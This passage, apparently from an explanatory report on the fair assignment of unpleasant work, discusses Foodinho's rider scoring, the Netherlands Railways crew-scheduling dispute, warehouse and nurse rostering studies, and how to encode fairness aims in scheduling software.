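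A second investigation began after news reports that Foodinho had disconnected the account of a rider who had died in a road accident during a delivery. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the company's "excellence score", which covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform and used weights that differed between cities. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customers' ratings for 33%, work during the six busiest hours of the week for 17%, and missed bookings for 5%. Riders with higher scores got priority when new shifts opened on Mondays and Thursdays.

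In Florence, 62% of a rider's score depended on how much she worked and whether she worked weekend evenings. Foodinho also rescaled the scores within each city. If the riders' scores ran from 4 to 5, it stretched them to run from 0 to 5, which would turn a 4.2 into a 1. A rider who kept her weekends free could fall far behind colleagues with only slightly different records. The company maintained that riders chose their shifts freely, but its own figures showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, leaving none for riders at the back of the queue.

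Foodinho told the authority that it never disconnected riders, or excluded them from a shift, for refusing orders. But its records showed that operators had entered "reassignments", the company's term for refusing an order or cancelling it after accepting, as a reason for disconnecting riders. According to the company's training slides, a rider who refused every order in a shift lost the guaranteed place in it, though the rules could vary by city. According to the same slides, the riders' collective agreement also allowed the company to remove a rider's guaranteed place in adjacent shifts after a single refusal.

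The company said it removed guaranteed places to protect customers and the service. That is reasonable when a rider books a shift and refuses everything, because another rider could have used the place. Foodinho made a similar argument about missed bookings, and its rules were more generous than Deliveroo's, since riders could cancel without a penalty until a minute before the start. But a rider who cancelled often also made fewer deliveries, which lowered the largest part of her score. The company also never disclosed when refusals led to disconnection, so riders could not know the consequences of refusing.

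The authority concluded that the system unlawfully reduced work for riders who declined it. A court in Palermo had already ruled in November 2023 that three of the four parts of the score (deliveries, busy hours and missed bookings) were discriminatory. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho said it would not contest the measures the authority required and would pay a reduced amount of the €5 million fine.

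Glovo's disputes in 2026 have been mostly about pay, but they also affect what riders lose by refusing work. The company has been under judicial control since February, after prosecutors in Milan argued that its pay was too low for a free and dignified life. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that the company offered its roughly 40,000 riders €14 an hour instead of €10. The prosecutors objected that an opaque formula for counting working time would leave out an average of three hours in every ten, reducing the €14 to €9.80 per hour worked. In August they asked the court to reject the plan, according to Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario non convince* (2026).

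In September a Turin court ruled that a rider whom Foodinho had dismissed was a full-time employee, and that the company owed him pay for the time he spent waiting for orders (Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante attesa* (2026)). When waiting is unpaid, a rider who turns down a bad order earns nothing until the next one arrives, even if she faces no penalty for refusing. Paid waiting removes that loss. But it also gives the company a stronger reason to insist that riders accept orders, so protecting them from penalties becomes more important.

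### Whether free acceptance makes an assignment fair

People can have a fair complaint about how unpleasant work is divided even when everyone who accepted it did so freely. The first experiment by Babcock and colleagues came close to meeting all four conditions. The students knew the payoffs, could refuse without a penalty, and faced no pressure beyond the clock. Women still volunteered 48% more often than men. Each acceptance was valid, but a woman could fairly object that the men had relied on her to give in first.

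Ana's consent gives the employer permission to assign her a task. Whether her share is fair also depends on how often the employer asked her colleagues, and on how easily she and they could refuse. If Ana says yes to every clean-up because nobody else will, the team may be treating her badly even though everyone agreed to the work they do.

The opposite policy, ignoring willingness altogether, has a serious drawback. Some nurses would like to work only nights, and an employer who rotates them onto days for fairness makes them worse off. The policy would also stop Ana, Ben and Cara from each keeping the shift they mind least, an arrangement all three prefer to full rotation.

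A ban does much less harm for tasks that everyone dislikes about equally, such as taking minutes. Rotating these tasks overrides hardly any real preferences, and it removes the advantage of waiting for somebody else to volunteer. When preferences differ, an employer can let people choose which unpleasant tasks they do while fixing how much each person does, as the Michigan physicists' scheduler does with its workload targets. Ana can then have every night shift she asks for, up to her share, without also being given the clean-up because she tends to say yes.

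If she asks for more than her share, the employer should first offer the extra shifts to Ben and Cara on the same terms. It should also let her agree to them for a few months at a time, because someone who wants nights in January may have a sick parent to care for by June.

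## How much efficiency a fairer assignment costs

Letting Ana have every night shift she asks for adds nothing to the team's burden, because nobody minds nights less than she does. Moving the clean-up from her to Cara raises the burden by one point. An employer who wants a fairer roster should know how much burden such changes add in total before deciding how many to make.

### The price of fairness

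The *price of fairness* is the proportion by which cost or total burden rises when an employer imposes a fairness condition, and it varies with the condition. Without one, the smallest total burden for Ana, Ben and Cara is 9 points, with Ana doing everything. The envy-free roster totals 13 points, so its price of fairness is (13 − 9)/9, or 44%.

| Condition | Smallest weekly total that meets it | Price of fairness |
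|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | |
| Worst-off rule | 10 | 11% |
| Envy-free | 13 | 44% |
| Full rotation (weekly average) | 17 | 89% |

The efficiency loss also depends on how the points are scaled. If each person's points sum to 100, the envy-free roster also has the smallest total, so the loss is zero. Nearly all of the 44% loss comes from taking Ana's low numbers at face value, so the figure is only as reliable as those numbers.

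Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the measure in 2011 and worked out how much of the total benefit can be lost when people share something they want. Suppose nine employees finish work late, and the company minibus can take home either five who live in the same direction or any one of the other four. Everyone values a lift every night at 1, and a lift on a fifth of nights at 0.2. If the bus always takes the five, the benefits add up to 5. To give the person with the fewest lifts as many as possible, the company must give a fifth of the nights to the group and a fifth to each of the other four. Everyone then gets a benefit of 0.2, and the total falls by 64%, to 1.8.

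With n people, of whom k can ride together, the loss is 1 − n / (k(n − k + 1)). It is largest when k is (n + 1)/2, where it equals 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². This is also the upper limit on the loss under this rule when everyone's best outcome is worth the same. The limit is 25% for three people and 64% for nine, and it approaches 100% as the number of people grows. The loss is large when one plan serves many people at once and serving anyone else means abandoning it.

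A less strict rule, proportional fairness, maximises the product of everyone's benefits. Under it, the bus would take the five on five nights out of nine, and each of the others on one. The total benefit is about 3.2, a loss of 36%. For two people whose best outcomes are worth the same, this rule loses at most 6.7%, according to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025). The same paper proves that under both rules the largest possible loss grows as people's best outcomes become more unequal. It is greatest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

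These limits don't apply to unpleasant work, because a company can't lose more than 100% of a benefit but a burden can grow many times over. If Ana rated the three shifts at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the smallest total would be 0.9 and the envy-free roster would total 11.2, which is more than 1,100% higher. The extra burden would be 10.3 points, compared with 4 in the original example. An employer should therefore look at the extra points as well as the percentage.

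### The schedule that led to strikes

*Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) reports that drivers and guards at Netherlands Railways (NS) went on strike for several days in early 2001 to stop a new way of scheduling their work. Management wanted more punctual trains, and when crews change trains often, one late train delays the next. The new schedules therefore kept people on fewer routes and, in principle, let them change trains only during their meal break. Staff called the result "circling the church".

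Their main complaint was monotony, but the guards also complained about unfairness. Aggressive passengers were mostly a problem in the west of the country, and because crews now stayed close to home, a few depots had to deal with nearly all of them. The depot in The Hague did all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, where aggression was common. Its guards faced more abuse than their colleagues because of where they lived and because the objective included delays but not abuse, though nobody had decided that they should.

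In April 2001 the two sides agreed to start the new schedules in June as planned, but to let the works council, which represents employees, develop an alternative. If management rejected it, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The works council hired one consultancy with experience of social conflict and another, ORTEC, with expertise in logistics.

The project team talked to 700 people from all the depots, who asked above all for more variety. It then picked 300 employees at random and divided them into four groups of 75, which met several times for two-day conferences. Between meetings, planners translated the groups' preferences into settings for NS's scheduling program, TURNI, ran it hundreds of times in all, and brought the resulting schedules back for discussion. The employees could see how each proposal would affect the number of working days needed, the number of changes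 between trains and the variety at each depot. They narrowed the suggestions to five, and in May 2002 the works council chose "Sharing Sweet and Sour". Management accepted it after long negotiations over the details.

### The Sweet and Sour rules

Sweet work means varied routes and Intercity trains. Sour work is mainly old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. The rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum percentage of its work on lines with a lot of aggression. They also limit the standard deviation of such percentages across the depots, because a cap alone would let one depot stay just below the limit while another did no sour work.

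A further rule limits repetition. For each duty, meaning one person's day of work, the program calculates

repetition = number of routes travelled / number of different routes travelled.

A guard who makes eight trips on three different routes has a score of 8/3, about 2.67. Eight trips on two routes would score 4. The average over all duties must be below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0. A monotonous day is therefore acceptable if more varied days offset it, but a depot can't have monotonous work all year.

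The program still mainly minimized the number of duties needed to run the trains, so it handled fairness mostly through constraints, with some extra penalties. The rules didn't make the depots equal. The Hague still does most of the work on the Zoetermeer line, but other depots now do some of it, which staff in The Hague regarded as a major improvement. Guards at those other depots now meet aggressive passengers too, and some depots lost sweet work.

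NS introduced the rules in December 2002, and the dispute ended. That doesn't prove fairness ended it, because the new schedules also gave people the variety they had asked for, and hundreds of them had helped design the rules.

### Where the $4.8 million came from

Abbink and colleagues report that schedules built under the new rules saved NS a net $4.8 million or so a year, or 1.2% of personnel costs. The 2004 timetable contained 3.2% more work than the 2003 one but needed only 1.2% more duties, which is a saving of about 2%, or over $7 million. Management gave up more than $2 million of this to make the schedules more acceptable to staff.

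The Sweet and Sour rules applied in both years, so they can't explain the difference between them. NS had also used TURNI since 2000, including for the schedules that caused the strikes. The planners may have learned to get more out of the program, or the extra trains may have made it easier to fill a working day without gaps. What the figure does establish is that NS could keep its fairness rules and still cut costs. (Four of the five authors worked for NS, for ORTEC or for the company that made TURNI, so they had some interest in a good result.)

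To measure how much the fairness rules reduce efficiency, NS would have to schedule the same timetable with and without them. The project team compared its proposals with the disputed schedules by number of duties, but the paper doesn't give the results. It does report that for 2005, NS hoped to save another 2.5% by relaxing some of its other rules, for example by cutting the time allowed for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20. An employer may save more by relaxing other rules than by relaxing its fairness rules.

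The new schedules also had effects that the number of duties doesn't measure. Drivers had to learn more routes before the schedules could start, and the traffic controllers complained that the more complicated duties were harder to repair after a serious disruption. But the share of trains on time rose from about 80% to 85%, even though management had designed the earlier schedules for punctuality. New trains and better track maintenance account for some of that increase.

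### How the price rises along the way

A depot that receives a fair share of sour work still has to divide it among its groups of guards, each with its own rotating roster. NS usually distributed the duties evenly among the groups first, then built the best roster it could for each group from those duties. *Is Equality always desirable?* (Breugem, Dollevoet and Huisman, 2017) tested how much efficiency is lost by putting even distribution first, using four sets of duties from the Utrecht depot. Each set covered three groups with 18 to 30 guards in total.

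The fairness penalty depends on the gap between the highest and lowest group averages for five features: length of duties, attractive trains, aggression, double-deckers and repetition. A gap of ten minutes in average length counts as much as a gap of five percentage points in work with aggression. A second penalty measures how unattractive the rosters themselves are. For example, a rest of less than 16 hours between duties adds 30 points, and a week with an above-average share of long duties or aggression adds fewer. The fairness penalty can be low even when the rosters are bad, if they are equally bad for every group.

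The program looked for the most attractive rosters at one level of fairness, then tightened the requirement slightly and started again, until no roster could meet it. This produced between 12 and 22 or 23 best compromises per set, and the curves through them all had a similar shape. In nearly every case, the first quarter of the possible improvement in fairness caused almost no loss of attractiveness. Closing 60% of the gap between the least and most fair rosters caused 8% to 38% of the possible loss. The last steps reduced attractiveness disproportionately, and in one set a tiny final gain in fairness made the rosters much worse. By dividing the duties first, NS would at best end up at the end of the curve where gains in fairness reduce attractiveness most.

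The exact figures changed a little as the work developed. Breugem's *Crew Planning at Netherlands Railways* (2020) reports that 65% of the gap could be closed for 8% to 41% of the loss. The journal version, *Is Equality Always Desirable?* (2022), also concludes that planners need to take the trade-off into account.

These percentages are shares of a range, so they make the loss sound larger than it was. In the set where fairness took 38% of the possible loss, the penalty for unattractive rosters ran from 1,104 to 1,175. Choosing the fairest rosters raised it by about 6%, and going 60% of the way raised it by about 2.4%. A manager who rejected that change because of the 38% figure would give up a large gain in equality to avoid a small loss in quality. The ranges in the other sets were different, so NS couldn't assume that the loss would be this small everywhere.

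### Who pays the price

An average loss of 2.4% can still be a large loss for a few people. Some of the groups in Utrecht worked only early shifts, some worked late and night shifts, and the mixed groups worked all three. As Breugem and his colleagues tightened the fairness requirement, the mixed groups' rosters got worse much faster than those of the other groups. Rosters for the late and night groups hardly changed, and some improved. In two of the four sets, the mixed group had only four members.

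The likely reason is that a group that works only early shifts can receive only early duties, while a mixed group can receive any duty. The program therefore evens out the averages by moving awkward duties into and out of the mixed group's roster. The guards in the mixed group have accepted irregular hours, and they then get worse rosters because they are easier to schedule, whereas Ana at least gets extra shifts because she minds them less.

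So the program can satisfy its measure of fairness in a way that many people would call unfair. The measure covers the kinds of work each group receives, but not how the work fits together over a week, including the rest between shifts. Breugem suggests including the distribution of attractiveness in the measure, or favouring the worst-off group, but warns that the rules might then be harder to explain to staff. It would be simpler to prevent the program from making any group's roster more than, say, 5% less attractive than it would be without the fairness rules. The program would then stop at different points on the curve for different depots, but four people would no longer get a much less attractive roster to make the work more equal for everyone else.

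The most efficiency an employer can lose also depends on how it divides its staff into groups. Breugem proves that giving every group the same average share of each kind of work loses at most 1 − s of the total benefit, where s is the smallest group's share of the workforce. The worst case arises when only the smallest group has any use for a particular kind of work. If that group has 10 of 50 employees, equal averages give it a fifth of what it could use and the rest goes to people who don't care, a loss of 80%. With two groups of 25, the limit is 50%. For the depot's groups of 14, 12 and 4, it is 87%. The losses in the experiments were all far smaller, and unequal group sizes didn't seem to increase them. The formula is a reason to avoid very small groups, but it doesn't predict the actual loss well.

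### Why fairness is cheap in some workplaces

A large European rail freight company had a problem similar to NS's. Its drivers disliked duties that began early in the morning, and some depots had many of them while others had none. When researchers added fairness conditions to the scheduling program, it spread the unpopular duties much more evenly across depots, and costs rose only slightly.

One reason the cost is so low is that a large company can usually choose among many schedules that cost nearly the same. The supermarket's fish counter is an extreme case, because taking turns among people on the same wage costs no extra money. Taking turns may still add a lot to the total burden if one of them hardly minds the smell and another can't stand it. The freight rail results therefore don't contradict the 44% for Ana, Ben and Cara, because the freight company measured money, while the 44%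 measures how bad the work is for the people who do it.

Geography can make a fair assignment less efficient. In the example by Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, the fair division increases the two couriers' total distance by 38% (from 8 to 11) because both have to travel down the same road.

When couriers' paths overlap less, the added delivery time depends on how far the platform goes toward equalizing earnings. Suppose Ana waits in the centre of town and Ben on the edge, and each earns the same amount for every order. A program that always picks the nearest courier gives Ana eight of the next ten orders and Ben two. To equalize their earnings, it must move three of Ana's orders to Ben. Moving the first adds 1 minute to its delivery, the second adds 5, and the third adds 12.

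| Orders moved to Ben | Orders for Ana and Ben | Extra minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 18 |

Two moves close two thirds of the gap for a third of the delay. The curves from Utrecht probably bend for the same reason, since a good program starts with the changes that close the most of the gap per minute of delay. How large the delay looks depends on what the platform compares it with. If an average order takes 25 minutes from start to finish, 18 extra minutes over ten orders is a 7% increase. If the platform counts only the ride to the restaurant, and that averages 3 minutes, the same delay is a 60% increase. A company can therefore cite 60% to oppose a fairness rule or 7% to advertise it.

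### What simulations leave out

A simulation can replay last month's orders under a different rule, but usually with people behaving as they did before. Under equal earnings, Ana would have less reason to wait in the busy centre. If she moved somewhere quieter, deliveries would slow down by more than 18 minutes, and the simulation would have underestimated the delay caused by the fairer rule. Ben might refuse the order that takes him 12 minutes out of his way. But under the original rule he might give up after a week of getting two orders in ten, and then the platform would have to find another courier or send Ana to the edge of town. A simulation that keeps him waiting there makes the original rule look more efficient than it is.

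A small change in the number of resignations can cancel or double the cost of a fairer roster. Suppose a company spends €1 million a year on wages, a fairer roster costs 1% more, or €10,000, and hiring and training a replacement costs €5,000. The roster pays for itself if it prevents two resignations a year, even if it has no effect on how well people work. If it makes two of the most flexible employees leave, as the Utrecht results suggest it could, it costs twice what the program calculated. An employer can find out which happens by introducing the new roster at some sites before others and comparing how many people leave.

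Strikes are harder to include, because they are rare and nobody can reliably estimate their probability. According to Breugem, rail disruptions and strikes have been estimated to cost Dutch society hundreds of millions of euros. A model of the 2001 schedules that counted only delays and working days would have left this out. Nobody knows how many strikes a fairer schedule prevents, so an employer shouldn't use them to justify an unlimited loss of efficiency. But NS had a warning even without a model, because its staff objected as soon as they saw the details, months before the schedules took effect.

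## Who chooses the objective, and whether workers accept the result

The dispute at Netherlands Railways may have ended because the new rules shared unpleasant work better, or because hundreds of employees had helped to write them. Better sharing improves the *outcome*, meaning how much burden each person ends up with, while involving staff improves the *procedure*. A procedure is fair if people know the rule, had a say in it and can challenge mistakes, and if the rule applies to everyone equally.

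A fair procedure can still have an unfair outcome. If Ana, Ben and Cara draw lots for each shift separately, one of them will get all three in about one week out of nine. Conversely, a manager who gives Ben the weekend to punish him may produce the envy-free roster by accident.

Most workers can see the procedure more clearly than the outcome. Ben knows who drew up the roster, but not how bad a night is for Ana. If he trusts the procedure, he will probably accept the roster. An employer may therefore be able to win his acceptance without dividing the work any better.

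### The Alibaba warehouse experiment

In 2019 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba allowed an experiment with 50 pickers, who collect ordered goods from warehouse shelves. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that pickers care who gets which list of goods because some lists include heavier items or more walking. For 15 days, half of the pickers scanned a bar code to get their lists from an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person who, according to Olin Blog (2021), was secretly following the same algorithm.

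In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) found that the pickers who scanned a code thought the process was much fairer, by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average picker in the scanning group gave a higher rating than about five sixths of the other group. The scanning group also picked 17.9% more efficiently, or 15.6% after adjusting for workload, time of day and the workers' backgrounds. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers had similar results.

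Both groups had equally difficult lists, so a fairer division of work can't explain the gain. It probably arose because people work harder when they don't suspect favouritism. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the largest gains came from workers who were more sensitive to fairness.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The fairness ratings come from 108 daily questionnaires, about two per picker. Pickers at this warehouse normally took a printed list from a pile on a table, but neither group did so during the experiment. Some of the gap may therefore exist because pickers were suspicious of a person handing out lists, rather than because the algorithm reassured them.

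Their suspicion was mistaken, since the person could not favour anyone. But the pickers who trusted the algorithm had no better grounds for their view. They might have trusted it just as much if it had given them the heavier lists, at least until they compared lists with colleagues.

### Lower pay without complaint

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether workers notice a worse deal, which nobody tested on the Alibaba pickers. In the experiment, 382 players of the video game Minecraft tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

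| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | |
| Human with advice from the first AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| First AI, based on rules that people defined | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| Second AI, trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

Workers under a human manager felt unfairly treated when their rating was lower than the one they had given themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the first AI. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing less intention, and so less disrespect, in a machine's decision. They call the danger "silent exploitation".

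That term may be too strong for what happened. The human managers were generous, rating 46% of attempts as advanced when only 31% of workers' own ratings were that high. The first AI rated 88% as intermediate, which was also the most common self-rating. Its workers couldn't know that a human would have paid them more, and they couldn't talk to one another. In a real workplace people compare payslips, so workers would probably complain if an employer cut pay by 40%.

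The second AI's results suggest that people's tolerance has limits. Dong and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI management lowered motivation, because people felt that it reduced them to numbers or could not judge them with respect. In other experiments they cite, people preferred AI when they expected a human manager to be biased, so workers may be comparing the software with the boss they would otherwise have.

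When a manager took advice from the first AI, workers again reacted to disappointing ratings much as they did under a human manager alone. This is a reason to have a named manager answer for a roster, even if software produced it. People find it easier to complain to a person, and an employer needs those complaints to find out what is wrong.

### What nurses mean by a fair roster

The warehouse pickers, whose lists of goods were much alike, mainly wanted equal treatment. A nurse's roster, however, has to fit around children, illness and study. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, healthcare workers agreed on equality as the general standard, but thought that staff should settle particular conflicts by discussing whose need was more important. A program that treats everyone identically may therefore follow the workers' stated principle and still resolve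 these conflicts wrongly.

Drake's *e-Roster Policy* (2017) analysed 46 roster policies from Britain's National Health Service. All of them listed fairness as an aim, but none defined it, not even the 23 that had a section of definitions. Only 15 included an explicit measure, such as how many of each person's requests the manager had approved or how many Christmas shifts each person had worked. Approved requests are a poor measure of how much unpleasant work someone does. If Ben makes eight requests and gets four, while Ana makes two and gets both, he has more approvals and she has a higher success rate, but neither figure shows how many nights each of them worked.

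Drake notes that fairness could mean giving people the same, what they deserve or what they need. The policies mostly treated it as the same for everyone, without defining "everyone". A hospital could therefore have equal rosters within each ward but very unequal ones between wards. He also warns that powerful people may decide which rules get written down, sometimes at the expense of others. Unwritten rules can be unfair too. His earlier research found that managers seemed to apply or ignore them arbitrarily for certain staff.

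Managers and staff can also disagree about how fair the existing practice is. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, an Australian study, asked how fairly hospitals moved staff to other areas at short notice. On a scale from 0 (totally unfair) to 100 (totally fair), the average was 72.5 among 14 unit managers and 34.6 among nurses and midwives. All 14 managers thought their staff usually got the shifts they asked for, while about 60% of staff said their requests were usually or always supported.

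Fourteen managers is a small group, and opinions can't establish how evenly the managers shared out the moves. A count of who moved and how often would resolve much of the disagreement. One respondent wrote that the same people kept moving "because we do not complain". A program that treated people as content because they didn't complain would make this worse.

Written rules help only if people can see that managers follow them. In *Work Allocation Justice in Saudi Nursing*, nurses who knew of no clear policy wondered whether favouritism or discrimination explained their assignments. One nurse said that managers followed the supposed policy so inconsistently that it might be "just for show".

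Many nurses hope AI could be more neutral. Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, held four focus groups in Switzerland with 21 people (22 by the count in their results), including nurses, nursing aides and managers. None had used an AI scheduler, so the study is evidence only of what they expected. Participants hoped for fewer errors, less time spent on planning and a more even spread of shifts. They feared that software wouldn't notice when a colleague was exhausted, and they wanted people to make the final decision.

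One participant liked the idea that decisions would no longer feel personal, because this would take pressure off whoever makes them. That would help a conscientious head nurse, but it could also protect a careless one from complaints. Giving staff direct control doesn't guarantee fairness either. One hospital in the study had let nurses schedule themselves, and the same people often still got the unpopular shifts.

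### Consultation and union contracts

Workers can also help design the system before anyone uses it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated management system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members agreed on a design that they thought kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

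The experiment shows that such an agreement is possible, but the participants' opinion of a simulation is weak evidence about what would happen on a factory floor. Only three firms took part, and firms that agree to an experiment on consultation may have better labour relations than most. Milanez calls for tests with more people and in other sectors and countries. Agreement is easiest when a change helps both sides, as when Ana and Ben traded shifts and each got one they minded less. Deciding whether Ana or Cara should do the clean-up is harder, because one of them has to lose.

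In the United States, workers mostly get a formal say through union contracts. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one term on automated management or monitoring, and 42% didn't know. That leaves about 20% who said they had none, so the answers don't support the paper's statement that a majority "report lacking" such terms.

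The most common term, which 23% reported, requires the employer to notify workers about new tools. The survey also covered terms that require the employer to explain how it uses data, limit what it collects, and let workers see data, correct it or dispute decisions based on it. An employer could comply with all six terms and still run a program that minimises the wage bill and gives Ana every shift. She would know about the program and could correct its records, but she would have no say in its objective.

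Members whose contracts had such terms were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. A strong union could produce both the terms and the input, so this doesn't show that the terms gave members influence. Overall, 38% of members said they had such input and 34% said they didn't. About a quarter understood how the tools affected their jobs but felt they had no influence over technology at work.

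Most American workers don't have even this much. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the workforce, about 130 million people, has no union representation. Unless the law or the employer gives these workers another way to take part, the employer alone chooses the objective the AI uses to assign their work.

### When the majority votes for someone else to do it

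Voting gives workers a say, but it can also let a majority push the work onto the rest. Ben and Cara could outvote Ana and give her all three shifts, for a total burden of 9 points. Ana and Ben could also outvote Cara and give her all three, for a total of 21. Either roster leaves two of the three voters with no shifts, so a majority vote doesn't ensure that the one with the lower total burden is chosen.

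Kim and Lim (2024), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, tested this kind of vote in groups of three and five. A randomly chosen member proposed how to divide a loss, and the group voted. If the proposal failed, someone else might get to propose. Under majority rule, most of the successful proposals in groups of three put the whole loss on one person. In groups of five, either one person bore all of it or two people bore half each. In theory, majority voting can also lead to more equal divisions, but people usually did not choose them.

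To see why unanimity changes the result, suppose three people must divide 12 equally bad shifts. Under majority rule, one person can propose giving all 12 to a second. The third has good reason to agree, because they would get no shifts now but four on average in another round, so the proposal passes. If everyone must agree, nobody needs to accept more than the four they expect from another round, so each gets four. This protection is weaker when delay adds shifts. If every failed vote increased the total by 20%, each person would expect 4.8 shifts from another round, so the first proposer could take 2.4 and give the others 4.8 each.

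Colleagues who have to keep working together may treat one another better than laboratory participants do. But a majority can also burden a minority less openly, by voting on the weights. If three members of a team of twelve work all the night shifts, the other nine can vote to count a night as no worse than a day. The program will then show equal burdens, without anyone having voted to give the night workers a larger share of the unpleasant work.

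Newcomers are in a weak position because colleagues often agree on the rules before they arrive. In the Australian study, a manager said that established staff feel they are owed Friday evenings off and that it is "the young people's turn". This can be fair to people who stay. If staff carry 8 points a week for their first five years and 2 for the next five, someone who stays for ten years averages 5 points a week, but someone who leaves after four years averages 8. In that survey, 63% of the nurses and midwives had worked for their health service for five years or less, so many newcomers may leave before they get better shifts.

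Temporary and subcontracted staff may have no say at all, like the subcontracted nurses at the Turkish hospital.

### Who should set the weights

The employer usually sets the weights by default when it configures the software. The employer knows the costs and has to keep the ward staffed. But it also gains from a lower wage bill, and the Australian managers' ratings suggest that people in charge can badly misjudge how workers see the arrangement.

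Workers know best how unpleasant they find each task, so their own reports should count. They shouldn't decide how their points compare with a colleague's, since each would gain if their own points counted for more. A union or works council is better placed to negotiate that comparison because it can look at everyone's record, although it may favour the largest group of its members or the longest-serving ones.

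Legislators can protect people whom a union doesn't cover or a majority would ignore. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that rules negotiated by unions could easily become federal policy if Congress had the will. Federal rules could set notice, minimum rest or a limit on consecutive nights, but they couldn't sensibly set how many points a Saturday should count on a particular ward, because wards' needs differ too much. Drake found no scheduling rule that appeared in all 46 policies.

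The most defensible arrangement is therefore to divide the decision. Law and safety rules should set limits that no local vote can remove. Within those limits, the employer and the workers' representatives should agree on the objective and on how to compare people's burdens, and each worker should report their own preferences. The people who do most of the night work need their own say in that agreement, which should expire after about a year so that newcomers also get one. Before anyone votes, the employer should show the rosters that each option would produce, because few people can tell from a formula how many nights they will work.

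Requiring everyone's consent protects minorities, but the outcome depends heavily on what happens when people don't agree. If Ana does all three shifts now and the current roster continues until everyone accepts a new one, Ben and Cara can block any improvement. If full rotation begins instead whenever the three can't agree, each is sure to carry no more than their fair share on average, which is 3 points a week for Ana and 7 each for Ben and Cara. All three would do better if each kept the shift they mind least, with burdens of 2, 6 and 5. Ana would reject the worst-off rule because it gives her 5 points a week, or 4 with a running account.

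In a workforce of several hundred, one stubborn person could hold up an agreement that suits everyone else. Each group of workers could instead have a veto through its representatives, and an independent arbitrator could settle any disputes the representatives can't resolve.

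## Writing the objective for a more capable system

Once an employer and its workers' representatives have agreed on their aims, somebody has to write them in a form that software can apply. Most agreements will contain several aims, such as a low wage bill, little unpleasant work in total, and nobody doing too much of it. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, argues that most systems encode only the employer's conditions, such as cost ceilings and predicted demand, and that there is no technical reason to leave out workers' preferences. Standard methods can handle several aims at once, but the same aims can produce different rosters depending on how they are combined.

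### Weights, constraints and priorities

A weighted sum multiplies each aim by a number that reflects its importance and adds up the results. Suppose the employer minimises

total burden + w × largest burden,

where w is the weight on the most burdened person. If Ana does all three shifts, the sum is 9 + 9w. If she does nights and weekends and Cara does the clean-up, it is 10 + 5w. The two are equal when w is 0.25. Below that weight Ana does everything, and above it the program gives the same answer as the worst-off rule, however large the weight.

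No weight produces the envy-free roster. Its sum is 13 + 6w, which is always higher than 10 + 5w because the roster is worse on both counts. An employer who wants it has to add a constraint, such as one shift each. (Mahara's weights would also work, but they apply to people instead of aims.)

A third method ranks the aims in strict order. The program minimises the first aim and uses the second only to choose between rosters that tie on the first.

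| Instruction | Burdens of Ana, Ben, Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w below 0.25 | 9, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Weighted sum, w above 0.25 | 5, 0, 5 | 10 |
| One shift each, then the smallest total | 2, 6, 5 | 13 |
| At most 4 points each | No such roster | |
| Smallest total first, then the smallest largest burden | 9, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Smallest largest burden first, then the smallest total | 5, 0, 5 | 10 |

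Weighted sums always give an answer, but the right weight depends on the size of the workforce. In the hospital example, any weight above a third protects the porter when there are 400 colleagues, but the weight has to be above 3.3 when there are 1,300. If the hospital chose a weight of 1 when it was small and kept that weight as it grew, the porter would lose this protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

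Constraints don't have this problem, because no saving elsewhere can justify breaking one. CEPS lists minimum rest periods among the things an objective could include, but for this reason they are safer as constraints. Sometimes, though, no roster meets every constraint, as with the limit of 4 points each. The employer then has to leave a shift unfilled, bring in somebody else or relax a rule. It should choose between these in advance, because otherwise a tired manager may have to decide at short notice.

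A strict order has the opposite weakness from a weighted sum, since it allows no trade-offs. Exact ties are rare in a large workforce, so if cost comes first, a roster that saves one cent beats another that is far easier on the staff. The usual remedy is a tolerance, which counts close totals as ties. With a tolerance of one point, totals of 9 and 10 tie, and the program can choose the roster that puts less on its most burdened worker.

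### A sample specification

Most employers will need a mixture of the three methods. The following instructions are in order of priority:

1. Obey the law, the collective agreement and the safety limits, and give nobody a task that they lack the training or the health to do.
2. Give nobody more than 18 points in any four weeks.
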